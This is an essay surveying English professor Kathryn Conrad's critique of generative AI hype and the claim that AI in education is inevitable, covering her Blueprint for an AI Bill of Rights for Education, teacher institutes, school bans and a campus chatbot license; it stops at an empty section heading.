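# Kathryn Conrad on generative AI hype and the claim of inevitability in education

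## Who Kathryn Conrad is and how the position developed from 2023

Kathryn (Katie) Conrad is a professor of English at the University of Kansas and a critic of how schools and universities have adopted generative AI. Since 2023 she has argued that educators can choose whether to use it, that the choice belongs to them and their students, not to the companies selling it, and that anyone making that choice should consider the harms first. She set out this argument in "A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education", which appeared online in July 2023 and in the journal *Critical AI* in 2024. Her Blueprint builds on the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a nonbinding statement of principles from October 2022.

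By late 2025 Conrad's tone was sharper than in 2023, and she was publicly inviting educators to join a group that resists AI in teaching. Her own statements only partly settle whether she had come to reject the technology altogether.

Conrad came to the subject from literature. The *Institute Faculty* page of the American Association of Colleges and Universities lists her as a scholar of Irish and Northern Irish literature whose recent research concerns technology's role in human experience and in political and ethical relationships. She edited *Science, Technology, and Irish Modernism* (2019) with Cóilín Parsons and Julie McCormick Weng, so technology was part of her scholarship well before ChatGPT. She has also worked a little in surveillance studies, and some of that field's vocabulary appears in her account of AI. In *AI is an elephant in the classroom* (2023), an interview for the University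 of Kansas podcast When Experts Attack!, she called a generative model a "leaky container" because what a user types in sometimes comes back out nearly unchanged.

Conrad has since taken on more roles in the field. In April 2025, Helen Beetham introduced her on the *imperfect offerings* podcast as associate editor of *Critical AI* and co-director of the AI & Digital Literacy project, which Conrad runs with her Kansas colleague Sean Kamperman in partnership with the National Humanities Center. Conrad also sits on the first board of advisors of the AI Pedagogy Project at Harvard's metaLAB and writes an occasional blog, *Pandora's Bot*.

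### Generative AI, language models and chatbots

A large language model, or LLM, is generative AI for text. Its developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict the next token. When a user asks a question, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. After training and before release, people rate or correct sample answers, and the developers use this feedback to adjust the model. Conrad draws attention to these workers, some of whom spend their days filtering out violent or abusive material.

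A chatbot is an interface that takes turns with the user, and chatbots are decades older than LLMs. Conrad says the change came after 2017 with the transformer, which weighs the elements of a sequence against their context and so produces far more natural-sounding text. OpenAI put a chatbot on top of such a model and released it in November 2022 as ChatGPT. The model can be separated from the chat window, which matters to Conrad because she sees the chat format as a choice the companies could have made differently.

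Conrad also has a practical reason for being particular about terms. "AI" includes spellcheckers and the software behind facial recognition, so a course rule that only mentions "AI" leaves students unsure which tools it covers. She used to recommend the writing aid Grammarly to her own students. When it added a generative component, students who had followed her advice could no longer be sure they were within the rules. In the Blueprint she uses the industry's phrase "generative AI" but objects to it in a footnote, and says that the linguist Emily Bender's "synthetic media machines" would be more apt.

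### From classroom experiments to the Blueprint

Conrad was teaching with chatbots in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. She told When Experts Attack! that the aim was to help her students and herself understand their relationship to technology, "less about the technology and more about us". Partly because of that experience, she began experimenting with the new models in the fall of 2022 to find out what they could do. She had more practice with chatbots than most of the people urging her profession to adopt them, so she did not fit the caricature, common in press coverage at the time, of sceptical teachers as people frightened of technology, which the Blueprint complains about.

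The Blueprint grew out of Conrad's conversations with other educators on social media in the first half of 2023, during which somebody pointed her to the White House document. Anna Mills, Maha Bali, Autumm Caines and others who were writing about AI in teaching commented on the earliest draft. In June, Kansas and Missouri educators met at the university's Hall Center for the Humanities for a summit on AI and digital literacy, and Conrad says their concerns helped her sharpen the text.

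The Blueprint's most quoted line is probably its mildest. In *Sneak Preview*, the title under which the education network NORRAG reissued the Blueprint that November, Conrad (2023) wrote that the point was "not to banish LLMs" but to encourage systems whose makers obtain their training data ethically, design the product with educators, students and community stakeholders, and pay careful attention to access, equity and learning goals. She wrote in the same essay that the commercial products of 2023 failed the first two conditions, because their makers had scraped creative work without consent and had consulted neither teachers nor students. The line therefore allows mainly for software that nobody was yet selling.

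The Blueprint also lets each instructor decide whether and how to use generative systems, as long as students' rights are protected, and it protects instructors who choose not to use them from pressure and penalties. Conrad therefore treated refusal as a legitimate option from the start. She asked for training in critical AI literacy, an understanding of how the systems work, where they fail, what they might be good for and whom they harm, and she said explicitly that instructors can teach it without making students use the tools.

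Conrad made her warmest comments about AI in this period in the podcast interview she recorded in October 2023. She said that AI "as a technology" has great potential and that "It's obviously awesome." The interviewer had just asked to end on a positive note, after a long discussion of pirated books, biased facial recognition and detection software that falsely accuses students who are not native speakers of English, but Conrad backed up her praise with a reason. She blamed the problems on the particular companies that had built the systems and the economic and social conditions they had built them under. If that is right, others could do better, and she suggested universities, which already employ computer scientists, philosophers, anthropologists and literary scholars. They could design interfaces for education and perhaps train their own models on data they had checked, though Conrad allowed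 that this last idea might be "the pie in the sky part".

In the same conversation she objected to guidance in some schools that amounted to telling teachers to stop using AI entirely. "I don't really want to see a blanket policy anywhere," she said. She wanted guidance and protections to apply everywhere, and teachers to keep the decision about using AI.

### The institutes and the lost grant

From 2024, much of Conrad's work on AI went into training teachers. She and Kamperman held a first institute that year for teachers from the Kansas City area, and then planned a national one for June 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds humanities research and teaching, announced a grant of $218,732 to the pair for the second, an in-person institute on critical AI literacy for secondary and college humanities instructors (NEH, 2024).

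The University of Kansas reported in September 2025, in *New guide helps educators build critical AI literacy*, that the grant, like the agency's others, had been lost to funding cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The cuts targeted the agency's spending in general, so the loss does not indicate official disapproval of what Conrad and Kamperman were teaching. The national institute still took place on the Kansas campus.

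The two then wrote an essay based on the institutes, "Building Critical AI Literacy: An Approach to Generative AI", for a special issue of the journal *Thresholds in Education*. It offers educators a way to study generative AI before deciding whether to use it. The university's article about the essay also mentions everyday uses for the tools, such as drafting a rubric or matching a lesson plan to state standards. Those remarks come from Kamperman, the only person the article quotes, and co-writing the essay does not mean Conrad agrees with them.

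Conrad was meanwhile speaking to wider audiences. Isch (2025), in *KU Professor to Speak on AI Ethics April 3*, announced her free public lecture at the University of the Ozarks, "Pandora's Bot: The Ethics of Generative AI". Later in April, she spoke with Beetham, who had been drawn to the Blueprint because it starts from human rights. Beetham's reading list for the episode includes the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education's report to the General Assembly on AI in education. Beetham lists it as one of the resources they touched on and does not credit Conrad with an advisory role in it. The list also includes "Burn It Down", an article by Melanie Dusseau, an English professor at the University of Findlay. So open resistance to AI was already part of Conrad's public conversation in the spring of 2025, half a year before her posts about it.

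### The Library of Babel Group

In October 2025 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law published *The Library of Babel Group* (2025), a short online statement for a new international coalition of educators who oppose the spread of surveillance, automation and data collection in teaching, research and creative work. The name comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story that is partly about the danger of "words without thoughts". The group wants to build "a community of solidarity and resistance practice", spread its members' work across countries and disciplines, share resources, and develop a shared humanist idea of education. The center hosts the group's early work, and people join by signing up for a mailing list.

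On 20 October, five days after the page went up, Conrad quoted its opening sentence on the social network Bluesky and added, "Join us." "Us" most naturally means that she counted herself a member, but it does not show that she was a founder or an officer. The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law names no members in its statement.

Other posts from those weeks are weaker evidence. The tags #AIRefusal and #AIResistance appear on Conrad's feed in messages that other people wrote. She reposted one without comment and added "Preach" to another, about the gulf between creative workers and AI's promoters. That reply endorses a complaint about hype, but not any particular policy on classrooms. Her own words are a better guide to her temper. In response to a headline asking whether an AI copy of a patient should help decide if that patient lives or dies, she wrote "F*** no. Next question."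 And on 10 November she wrote that she had hit "the breaking point" with the University of Michigan, her alma mater, over its plans for a data center, and published a letter to it about its embrace of AI.

The Library of Babel Group refers newcomers to an open letter that is much more definite than the group's own statement. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI (2025)* dates from July of that year and had gathered 1,396 signatures, starting with Dusseau's, of which the site had verified 1,240. The signatories declare that they do not support the use of generative AI in education. They pledge not to use it to mark student work or design any part of a course, and not to rewrite a curriculum to make room for it in the name of AI literacy. Many members of the group signed. Conrad's name is not on the published list, although some signatories chose to be anonymous.

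### What changed and what did not

Conrad still seemed to hope for a better kind of AI in 2025, so her change since 2023 was not a simple conversion from finding AI awesome to wanting it gone. On 1 November 2025, during her angriest period, she praised a TED talk for "suggesting alternative AI futures" and was delighted that the speaker had shown one of her own images on the big screen. But she no longer expressed her 2023 hope that universities would build the better systems themselves, and by the time of the Michigan letter she was writing to a university as part of the problem.

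Shah et al. (2026), in *Refusing Educational Technology*, describe "critical optimists" as people who point out the harms of educational technology but insist that it can be repurposed to benefit minoritized communities. They consider this position untenable, even dangerous, because critical optimists never seriously consider refusing the technology and so help tools such as generative AI spread unchecked. Conrad sounds much like a critical optimist in her 2023 interview, where she lists harms and ends by hoping for better systems. But the criticism does not apply to her Blueprint, which protects teachers who refuse. I think the change after 2023 was one of emphasis, since she had always allowed for refusal and by late 2025 was recruiting for a group that practised it.

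She has not softened her demand for legislation either. In 2023 she wanted the White House principles "enshrined in law and enforced", and in October 2025 she responded to the California governor's veto of a bill on young people's use of chatbots with a sarcastic "Color me surprised." Her earlier position could conflict with that of her new allies over individual teachers' choices. The open letter's signatories ask institutions to respect their right to refuse, which the Blueprint grants. But the Blueprint also leaves teachers free to use chatbots if they respect students' rights, a choice the signatories do not support.

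## Hype and the claim that AI in education is inevitable

Conrad opposes a three-step argument. The first step is the claim that generative AI will inevitably spread through work and daily life, whatever educators do. The second is that students must therefore learn to use it, and the third is that courses must therefore include it, so a teacher who declines is letting students down. The inevitability claim rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must follow. The other two steps also depend on the assumptions that people need lessons to use these tools and that ordinary courses are the place to give them.

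The word "inevitable" can also stand for three different claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that many people use generative AI, which surveys can show. The second is that no course can keep it out, which depends on what teachers can enforce. The third is that schools should adopt it, which is a recommendation that usage figures alone cannot establish.

Hardly anyone disputes that students use AI. *College students, professors are making their own AI rules* (Gaines, 2026) reports a July 2025 poll by Inside Higher Ed and the Generation Lab in which about 85% of undergraduates were using AI for coursework, including brainstorming, outlining papers and studying for exams. Roughly 19% said they had used it to write full essays, and more than half of those who used AI for coursework had mixed feelings about it.

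Whether a course can exclude AI depends on where students do the work. The University of Missouri-Kansas City's *Critical AI Literacies for Higher Education* warns faculty that AI enters a course "whether we invite it in or not". That is hard to deny for homework. But Watkins and Monroe (2026), in *Using AI as a Divisive Topic to Create Pedagogical Opportunities*, describe a colleague, Robert Cummings, who spent his career promoting classroom technology and has now gone back to pen and paper, with no personal devices in the room. He can keep chatbots out of class and the writing students do there, but students can still use them at home before class.

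The history of film shows that a technology can be widely used without being widely adopted in classrooms. According to Mishra and Heath (2024), cinema changed society profoundly but did not dramatically alter what went on in classrooms. Schools responded by teaching film literacy and critical viewing rather than making film their way of teaching, which is close to what Conrad wants for AI. The comparison is limited because students can use AI to write their essays, which they could not do with film.

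### Conrad and Kamperman's reply

Conrad and Kamperman (2025), in *Building Critical AI Literacy*, put much of the blame for the disruption of education on a "relentless juggernaut of hype and techno-determinist rhetoric", and suggest that the technology itself may not be the main cause. They find this determinism even in programs that sound neutral.

Conrad and Kamperman say that most of the AI literacy workshops that followed ChatGPT teach people to operate the tools. When the workshops cover ethics, they usually discuss when to use AI and how to disclose it, and seldom how companies built and trained the systems. One framework, from Barnard College, moves people from understanding AI to using it, then to analyzing it, and finally to creating it. This order makes critical thinking a step toward building more AI, and a student who decides at the analysis stage that the tools are not worth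 using will already have used them. Conrad and Kamperman call such programs useful, but object that the programs take widespread adoption for granted.

Conrad and Kamperman find the same assumption in a remark by Cynthia Breazeal, an MIT professor who works on AI curricula for schools. She told Education Week in 2023 that "the AI genie is out of the bottle". Conrad and Kamperman answer that the genie stands for a theory of human desire that is credible but "does not fully capture how people relate to technology". They do not spell out the theory, but presumably it is that people who can have their wishes granted will never give up that power. The undergraduates with mixed feelings are some evidence against this, because they do not sound as if AI has given them what they wanted, although they were using it anyway.

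Conrad and Kamperman also ask whose interests adoption serves. They draw on Antonio Byrd, a speaker at their 2024 institute, who argued that earlier alarms about a "literacy crisis" did more to impose outside agendas on the classroom than to empower teachers and students. AI companies have enormous computing bills to cover, and schools are a large market. Conrad and Kamperman accept that some of the companies' enthusiasm is sincere. A company that profits from adoption can also be right that adoption is coming. But the forecast can help bring adoption about, because a school that believes AI is unavoidable is more likely to buy it, and the next school then sees that purchase as evidence that the forecast is right.

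Conrad and Kamperman point to the early 1990s, when enthusiasts expected personal computers and the internet to solve education's problems of equity. Some writing scholars had doubts at the time. Lester Faigley tried electronic discussion forums in his classes and found the talk fragmented and, in Conrad and Kamperman's paraphrase, "somewhat allergic to truth". After decades of misinformation, polarization and screen addiction, they judge that the optimists were "quite off", and so feel safe in rejecting the claim that students must build AI into their workflows "or end up on the streets".

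The history supports only part of this. The internet's promoters correctly predicted that it would reach nearly every school and office, but they overestimated how much good it would do. The 1990s are therefore a reason to doubt that adopting AI will improve education, but if anything they suggest that AI will spread.

Conrad and Kamperman's comparison with cars has a similar problem. They write that techno-determinists expect generative AI to take hold as cars did, which "became inevitable" during the last century. The word "became" fits their argument, because cars became necessary through decades of decisions. Governments built roads and towns spread out to suit drivers, until many people had no other way to get to work. Different decisions would have left other options open. But somebody who refuses to drive in one of those towns today changes very little and makes their own life much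 harder. The comparison favors deciding early and together, and it is discouraging for a lone teacher who opts out once everyone else has adopted AI. Handheld computers, which Conrad and Kamperman mention in the same sentence, are a better example for their argument, since most teenagers own a phone and many schools still keep phones out of class.

### AI literacy and critical AI literacy

Conrad and Kamperman use "AI literacy" to mean training that treats AI as a tool to master, with little attention to its context. Critical AI literacy, as in the Blueprint, starts with how the systems work and whom they harm, and the essay adds the question of who gains from them. The question of "whether, and perhaps how" to bring them into teaching comes after these. The two approaches differ largely in order, and critical AI literacy can include a good deal of AI use.

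The 23 participants in the 2024 institute, most of them teachers, tried ChatGPT, Gemini and two products made for schools, Khanmigo and MagicSchool. One team designed a lesson in which students generate a song in the style of a particular singer and help write a rubric to judge it. Another had students program chatbots as friends or enemies to study how a bot's manner positions the person talking to it. Participants also drafted AI policies, and two participants used theirs as the starting point for a school district's policy. According to the essay, Conrad was also an advisor on the UN Special Rapporteur's recommendations on AI in education.

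Critics sometimes call this outlook "doomerist", a word usually used for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Conrad and Kamperman reject the label. They say "critical" means both "carefully evaluating" and "vital", and need not mean fault-finding, although they add that there are many faults to find. The label plainly doesn't fit in its usual sense, since Conrad's complaints concern copied books, badly paid workers and biased software. In 2023 she told When Experts Attack that people disagree about whether today's systems have anything to do with fantasies of sentient robots. Conrad and Kamperman also report hearing a milder complaint, which has more merit, that so much attention to ethics discourages teachers from exploring what AI is good for. They concede that their position is "rather uncomfortable", because schools already rely on social media and other technologies with comparable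 faults, and they hope the discussion will lead people to reconsider those technologies too.

Sano-Franchini (2026), in *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?*, objects that the term "critical" has become too loose. She argues that ordinary users already check a chatbot's answers for mistakes, and that a critical approach must be willing to challenge adoption itself. Conrad and Kamperman meet this standard in principle, since they begin with whether to use AI at all. Some of the institute's lessons meet it less clearly, such as one in which students generate a biography and look for the errors.

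*An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* goes further than either. Its signatories "reject the narrative of its inevitability" and pledge to keep generative AI out of course design, which would rule out several of the institute's lessons. Helen Beetham and Emily Bender signed, but Conrad's name is not on the published list. Support has grown slowly, from 1,189 signatures in a copy from late November 2025 to 1,467 a year later. The count is rough because signatories verify themselves by clicking a link in an email, and the list includes entries for ChatGPT and a weaver named Ned Ludd. In *The Right to Resist*, Furze (2025) defends the letter against critics who see it as a backward attempt to ban AI. The letter's text supports him, since its pledges bind only the people who sign.

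### The case for teaching everyone to use AI

Breazeal called AI "the machine under everything" and said that all students need AI literacy if they are going to use computers or almost any other technology. Students who never open a chatbot still need to understand AI, because they use software that ranks, recommends and filters with it. This is a strong case for teaching all students about AI but a much weaker one for putting chatbots into every course, which Breazeal may not have been arguing for. Conrad and Kamperman's reference list includes a 2024 article Breazeal co-wrote, "Establishing AI Literacy before Adopting AI", whose title puts literacy before adoption, as Conrad would.

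Conrad and Kamperman's editors, Watkins and Monroe (2025), were more willing to accept the forecast. In *Building AI Literacy*, their introduction to the same journal issue, they quote former Google head Eric Schmidt's advice that everyone, including teachers, adopt AI fast or become irrelevant. They write, "It sounds like Silicon Valley hype, but Schmidt is probably right," and cite as evidence ChatGPT's growth to over 400 million weekly users in little more than two years.

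Sano-Franchini cites Watkins and Monroe's introduction as an example of treating uptake and investment as proof of inevitability, when such figures may reflect only short-term marketing success. This criticism has some merit, since Watkins and Monroe themselves describe companies giving college students free premium subscriptions, which OpenAI promoted with a slogan about getting through finals. But these offers are unlikely to account for all of those 400 million people.

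Watkins and Monroe have always had reservations about AI. They compare it to a tsunami, warn that it can be destructive and say that teachers cannot trust the companies. The tsunami comparison has the same fault as the genie one, because it makes the arrival of AI look like something nobody decided. By 2026 they were arguing, as Conrad does, that colleges must teach AI as a subject of critical inquiry, and that this "doesn't necessarily mean using AI".

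Employers' demand for AI skills is the hardest part of the case for Conrad to answer. Doug Ward, who is also at the University of Kansas, discusses a ranking of 496 universities by "AI readiness" in which Kansas tied for 373rd. He is wary of the ranking because the group behind it sells consulting, but he thinks the result is about right. He regrets it because students want guidance and employers increasingly want graduates who can show they can work with AI. TCU Magazine's *How TCU Is Teaching Students to Work Alongside AI* (2026) describes faculty at Texas Christian University who emphasize AI literacy and critical evaluation as employers' expectations rise. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* makes the case most bluntly, calling resistance "neither realistic nor sustainable" and citing near-universal use among students and knowledge workers.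 The figure for workers comes from LinkedIn and Microsoft, which sells AI.

Even if employers want graduates who can use AI, that is a reason to teach it only if students need courses to learn it. Sano-Franchini doubts that they do, because companies design chatbots for people without expertise and graduates will manage them well enough at work. This was a good reply when she gave it in a talk in May 2025, but it is weaker now that AI agents carry out whole projects, because a person has to brief them, notice when they go wrong and judge the result. Much of that skill, however, is knowledge of the subject, which ordinary courses already teach. Someone who cannot tell a good market analysis from a bad one will not be able to tell whether an agent has produced a good one.

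### What the school bans test

In September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest school districts in the United States had announced restrictions on student use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. If inevitability means that schools have no choice, these announcements refute it, because both districts chose to restrict AI despite the pressure that Conrad describes.

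They do not show that students have stopped. A district can govern its classrooms and the devices it issues, but it has far less control over a phone at home. Blocks can fail even on school devices. In *Resisting GenAI in Education*, Emily (2025) writes that her daughter's district blocked ChatGPT on its devices, and her daughter's friends told her that students switched to Microsoft's Copilot. Emily supports mass refusal, so she had no reason to exaggerate the failure. This is one anecdote about one blocked product, and a ban that covers every product might work better. Enforcement would still be hard, because teachers cannot reliably tell when a student has used AI. Watkins and Monroe wrote in 2025 that no dependable detector existed.

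A ban that students evade at home can still keep teachers from having to assign AI and stop a district from teaching children that they need it. It can also give schools more time, which is the aim of a petition called *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools*. Its organizers do not deny that AI is spreading, but they say that a widespread rollout in schools "without oversight, community input, or evaluation" is not inevitable. The examples of New York and Los Angeles support that narrower claim.

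The bans show that adoption is a choice, as Conrad argues, but they are also the kind of blanket policy she objected to in 2023. Teachers in Los Angeles who have thought hard about the harms and still want to try one of the institute's lessons in class now have less freedom than they would under the Blueprint.

### Hype and current capability

"Hype" can mean exaggerating what AI can do or how much good it will do in schools. Critics of AI in education have often alleged both at once, but the evidence has moved sharply against their claim that AI's abilities are exaggerated.

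In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. One of Sano-Franchini's reasons to doubt an AI future, that these technologies "are not improving", is now wrong. An article from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) treats the idea of an AI revolution as an error and quotes an English professor's relief that the "A.I. apocalypse" had not yet reached his classes. He may well be right about his classes, but they are weak evidence of what the systems can do.

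AI has not caught up with skilled staff everywhere, either. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The two results are compatible, because a client can accept a freelance project that would fall short of a research group's standard for its staff. Saying that AI can already replace an expert is still an exaggeration, but it is closer to the truth than teaching students that AI produces only bland filler.

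The charge of hype holds up much better against claims about the benefits for schools. *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (Gaines, 2026), published by NPR in September, reported that teachers were planning lessons with AI and some districts were using chatbots to give students feedback, while research on how AI can help students was extremely limited. Better models do not replace that research, because a system can do a task well without helping a student learn to do it.

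Some of Conrad and Kamperman's case depends on the weakness of the tools they describe. When participants at the 2024 institute used AI to write parts of an essay on climate change, they got links to sources that did not exist, flat or stereotyped prose, and unoriginal arguments. MagicSchool's assistant, Raina, sometimes identified passive voice in passages that had none. These were fair observations in June 2024, but they are poor grounds for a policy in late 2026. Conrad and Kamperman also refer to "the inevitable inaccuracies of LLMs", although their essay argues against inevitability. Models still make mistakes, but the number and kind have changed too fast for anyone to call a particular weakness permanent. This rapid change also weakens their opponents' case, because a course that taught students to work around the faults of 2024 taught skills that soon went out of date.

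Most of Conrad's arguments do not depend on the tools being bad. If a company took books without permission, improving its model does not make that right. Whose interests adoption serves and who gets to decide become more pressing questions as AI takes on more paid work. Even with a better product, "everyone uses it" does not imply that "every course must include it." Her claim that students learn through the effort of writing may become stronger, because students have more reason to avoid that effort when a chatbot writes better essays.

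## Who decides: vendors, universities and the rights of teachers and students

Conrad thinks the companies that sell generative AI have had far too much influence over whether schools adopt it. In *A Blueprint For An AI Bill of Rights For Education*, Conrad (2023) links the way these companies see education to their failure to consult teachers and students. In her account, technology companies have long regarded education as a lucrative market, and they work in a culture that treats teaching as a job software can mostly do, equates learning with acquiring skills that earn money, and regards teachers and students as "founts of free training data".

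Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice president of education, told the New York Times that the company wants AI to become "part of the core infrastructure of higher education". *Against Technofeudal Education*, by The American Vandal, quotes the remark as a warning. Seeking customers is not wrong in itself, and textbook publishers do it too. Conrad objects that AI companies released their products first and teachers had to work out afterwards what they were good for. Her charge that the companies did not consult educators concerns the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and even then she acknowledged in a footnote that some educators were having productive conversations with technology companies.

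The complaint about training data covers both the works that companies collected to build their models and whatever students type in later. In a May 2023 blog post, "Data, Text, Image: How We Describe Creative Work Matters", Conrad called describing creative work as training data a "deliberately alienating reductionism". The Blueprint repeats the phrase and adds a remark by Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, who says that such language strips a work of the human creativity that copyright exists to protect. Conrad told When Experts Attack! that "data" also means poems and people's Instagram pictures.

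Replacing the word "data" would not settle the dispute. Developers do use poems as data, whatever else the poems are, and copyright law governs whether they need permission. But the word affects what people think to ask. They are more likely to wonder whether a company asked the poet if they hear that it took a poem than if they hear that it took a data point. Conrad's main concern is consent, and many writers share it. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, describe outrage at companies that use creative work without permission or payment.

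Teachers have more control over what students type in. When people tell Conrad that students give their data away all the time, as they often do, she replies that even if students have been burgled, a teacher shouldn't assign them to leave the door open. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) also protects student records in the United States. Conrad once had a class read the terms of use of the tools they used. She expected the students not to care, but what they found surprised everyone, including her.

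### The Blueprint's rights

Conrad starts from the White House Blueprint. When the Biden administration released it, as Klein (2022) explained to teachers, AI in schools mostly meant things like flagging students at risk of failing and grading essays automatically. The document has five principles:

- Systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have control over their data and built-in protection from its abuse.
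- They should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them.
- They should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and reach a human being who can fix problems.

Conrad quotes all five principles and wants them made law. She told When Experts Attack! that she loved them and then found a second page of caveats, under which the principles might not apply where national security was at stake.

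The principles did not become law. In a mid-2025 comment under Watkins's *Your Campus Already Has AI—And That's the Problem*, a writer who is evidently Conrad complains that the Biden White House dropped them as a talking point within months and moved on to contracts with OpenAI. The writer mentions editing the Blueprint and links to Conrad's newsletter. "Dropped" is a little harsh, because Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI still cited the White House Blueprint as a step to build on. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

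Conrad adds five rights for educators to the five principles. The first is input on purchasing and implementation, including the chance for experts in the relevant fields to question vendors before the institution adopts anything. The second is input on institutional policies about AI. The third is professional development, meaning institutional support for learning critical AI literacy, because Conrad does not expect teachers to fit it in on top of everything else. The fourth is autonomy to decide whether and how to use AI in their own courses. The fifth is protection of their existing legal rights. The demand for consultation has some precedent. Conrad recalls that when she first came to Kansas, the university asked faculty which learning management system made sense.

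Conrad proposes six rights for students, most of which address everyday confusion in the classroom. Guidance means the instructor says which specific tools students may use for each assignment. Consultation means students can ask about AI before handing in work without anyone presuming misconduct. Conrad thought this was too obvious to need saying until students told her they were afraid to ask. Privacy and creative control lets students opt out of assignments that may expose their creative work to surveillance or unpaid use. Notice means students know when software is assessing them, and they can always choose a human grader. The sixth right protects their legal rights, as it does for teachers.

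The remaining right, appeal, mainly concerns detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Conrad points out that detectors are themselves AI. She cites a Stanford study in which they flagged many essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written, although all the essays predated ChatGPT. For reasons of fairness, she considers falsely accusing a student worse than failing to catch one who cheated. She therefore thinks an accused student should get a conversation and a chance to show their work, and the instructor should need as much evidence as for any other misconduct charge.

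Students have since proposed something similar. Education Week (2026) described a student-written policy that lets teachers require an oral defense when they suspect AI use, and a science teacher in Florida has added oral defenses to his own rules. An oral defense tests what the student knows, which no detector can do. But it also means that a student who has done nothing wrong can face an extra exam because of a teacher's hunch, and some of the students whose work detectors wrongly flag most often may struggle to defend it in spoken English. Conrad's appeal is gentler because it starts with an invitation to talk.

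### A campus license, step by step

Transylvania University, a liberal arts college in Kentucky, shows how the rights would work in practice. In *AI threatens everything we value in higher education*, an article in the student newspaper, Axon and Orjala report that the university spent $120,000 on a year's access to ChatGPT, Google Gemini and NotebookLM for everyone on campus.

Under the Blueprint, faculty should have had a say before the purchase. Faculty had some input on policy, because two professors on the working group that reviewed the university's general AI framework got it revised, but faculty had no part in the purchase. The head of IT said she had relied on a survey, a review of spending and advice from the campus teaching center, but a survey does not let anyone question a vendor. The university's president said student government representatives had given input. The student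 body president remembered one vague meeting where the students generally opposed AI, and nobody followed up afterward.

One instructor at a professional development session counted sixty slides on using AI and one for teachers who did not want it. That slide offered an AI-written sample policy banning AI.

The university says the products are only for those who are interested. But suppose an instructor requires every student to draft a personal essay in the licensed chatbot, and one student refuses. The instructor's autonomy then conflicts with the student's rights to privacy and creative control. Conrad sides with the student, because teachers have autonomy only "so long as you respect student rights". The instructor would have to offer another way to do the assignment.

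If a lesson is about how chatbots write, the instructor can run the prompt and hand out the output, so students can criticize it without opening an account.

The Blueprint's opt-out applies only when an assignment may put the student's own creative work at risk of surveillance or unpaid use, and it is unclear whether a lab report counts as creative work. If the university's contract forbids the company to train on student work, the instructor can argue that much of the risk has gone, though the student can still object to the company storing drafts of a personal essay. A student who objects because of the energy that data centers use, or because they want to learn to write unaided, has no clear claim under the Blueprint's wording.

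Conrad seems to have noticed the gap, and in a comment under Watkins's essay suggests adding "a simple right to refusal" for both teachers and students. That right would protect every student who objects, but it would restrict instructors more, because a student could refuse to use a chatbot even in a course about chatbots.

The opposite conflict, in which a student wants to use the chatbot that the university has paid for and the instructor bans it, is probably just as common. The Blueprint supports the instructor's position, because none of the six student rights is a right to use AI. The legal rights clause should, however, protect a student whose disability entitles them to a particular tool.

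### Enforcement, speed and equal access

Conrad's proposed rights are not binding. She offered them as the start of a conversation, and her later comment suggests a modest use for them: asking administrators why a given right is no longer feasible and who made it so. Such questions might embarrass administrators but wouldn't stop them. To be enforceable, the rights would need to be written into a faculty contract, a vendor agreement or a statute. In August 2026, California legislators were considering a student privacy bill, AB 1159. Its sponsor, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, had found that digital course materials students must buy were collecting far more than coursework. EdTrust (2026) was still asking how colleges would protect students while building AI into teaching, advising and student services.

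Watkins calls the Blueprint thoughtful, but says most AI reached universities as free updates to software they already had, not through the deliberate purchases he and others had expected. In 2023, Blackboard, a learning management system, added AI features to its Ultra courses with no way to switch them off. A committee that reviews purchases never sees such an update. Conrad asks for input on "implementation" as well as purchasing, which covers these updates, but nobody can be consulted unless someone knows an update is coming. Universities could require vendors to ship new AI features switched off, and then decide whether to turn them on.

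Consultation also takes time. A faculty senate may need a semester to evaluate a product, which will have changed by then, and Watkins thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to adopt it in the usual sense. That is a good reason to consult faculty about conditions, such as what a company may store and whether teachers can switch a feature off, since those questions stay the same when the model changes. The pace of change does not explain why Transylvania consulted so little. Its two faculty representatives complained of an "unnecessarily condensed calendar", and because the licenses run for a year, the university could have arranged a proper review before each renewal. Such limited consultation is not unusual. An AAUP survey report found that administrations lead the adoption of AI with little input from faculty, staff or students, and that employees have few meaningful ways to opt out.

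The best argument for a campus license is that students will use chatbots anyway. Those who can pay will have better ones, and the rest will use free accounts on whatever terms the company sets. A license gives everyone the same product and lets the university negotiate over privacy. Transylvania's administrators defended their purchase as a way to protect data and said many people on campus were already using such tools.

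Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the license protects data. Under its agreements with OpenAI, Transylvania can request the company's latest independent audit report on privacy and security once a year. A university official said that it could sue if a company broke the agreement, but acknowledged that it was ultimately trusting the companies. A contract is still better than none for students who would have used a chatbot anyway, but requiring a chatbot creates a new privacy risk for those who would not have. No license can change how a company obtained the books it trained on, so it does not address Conrad's older complaint about consent.

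### Michigan's defense

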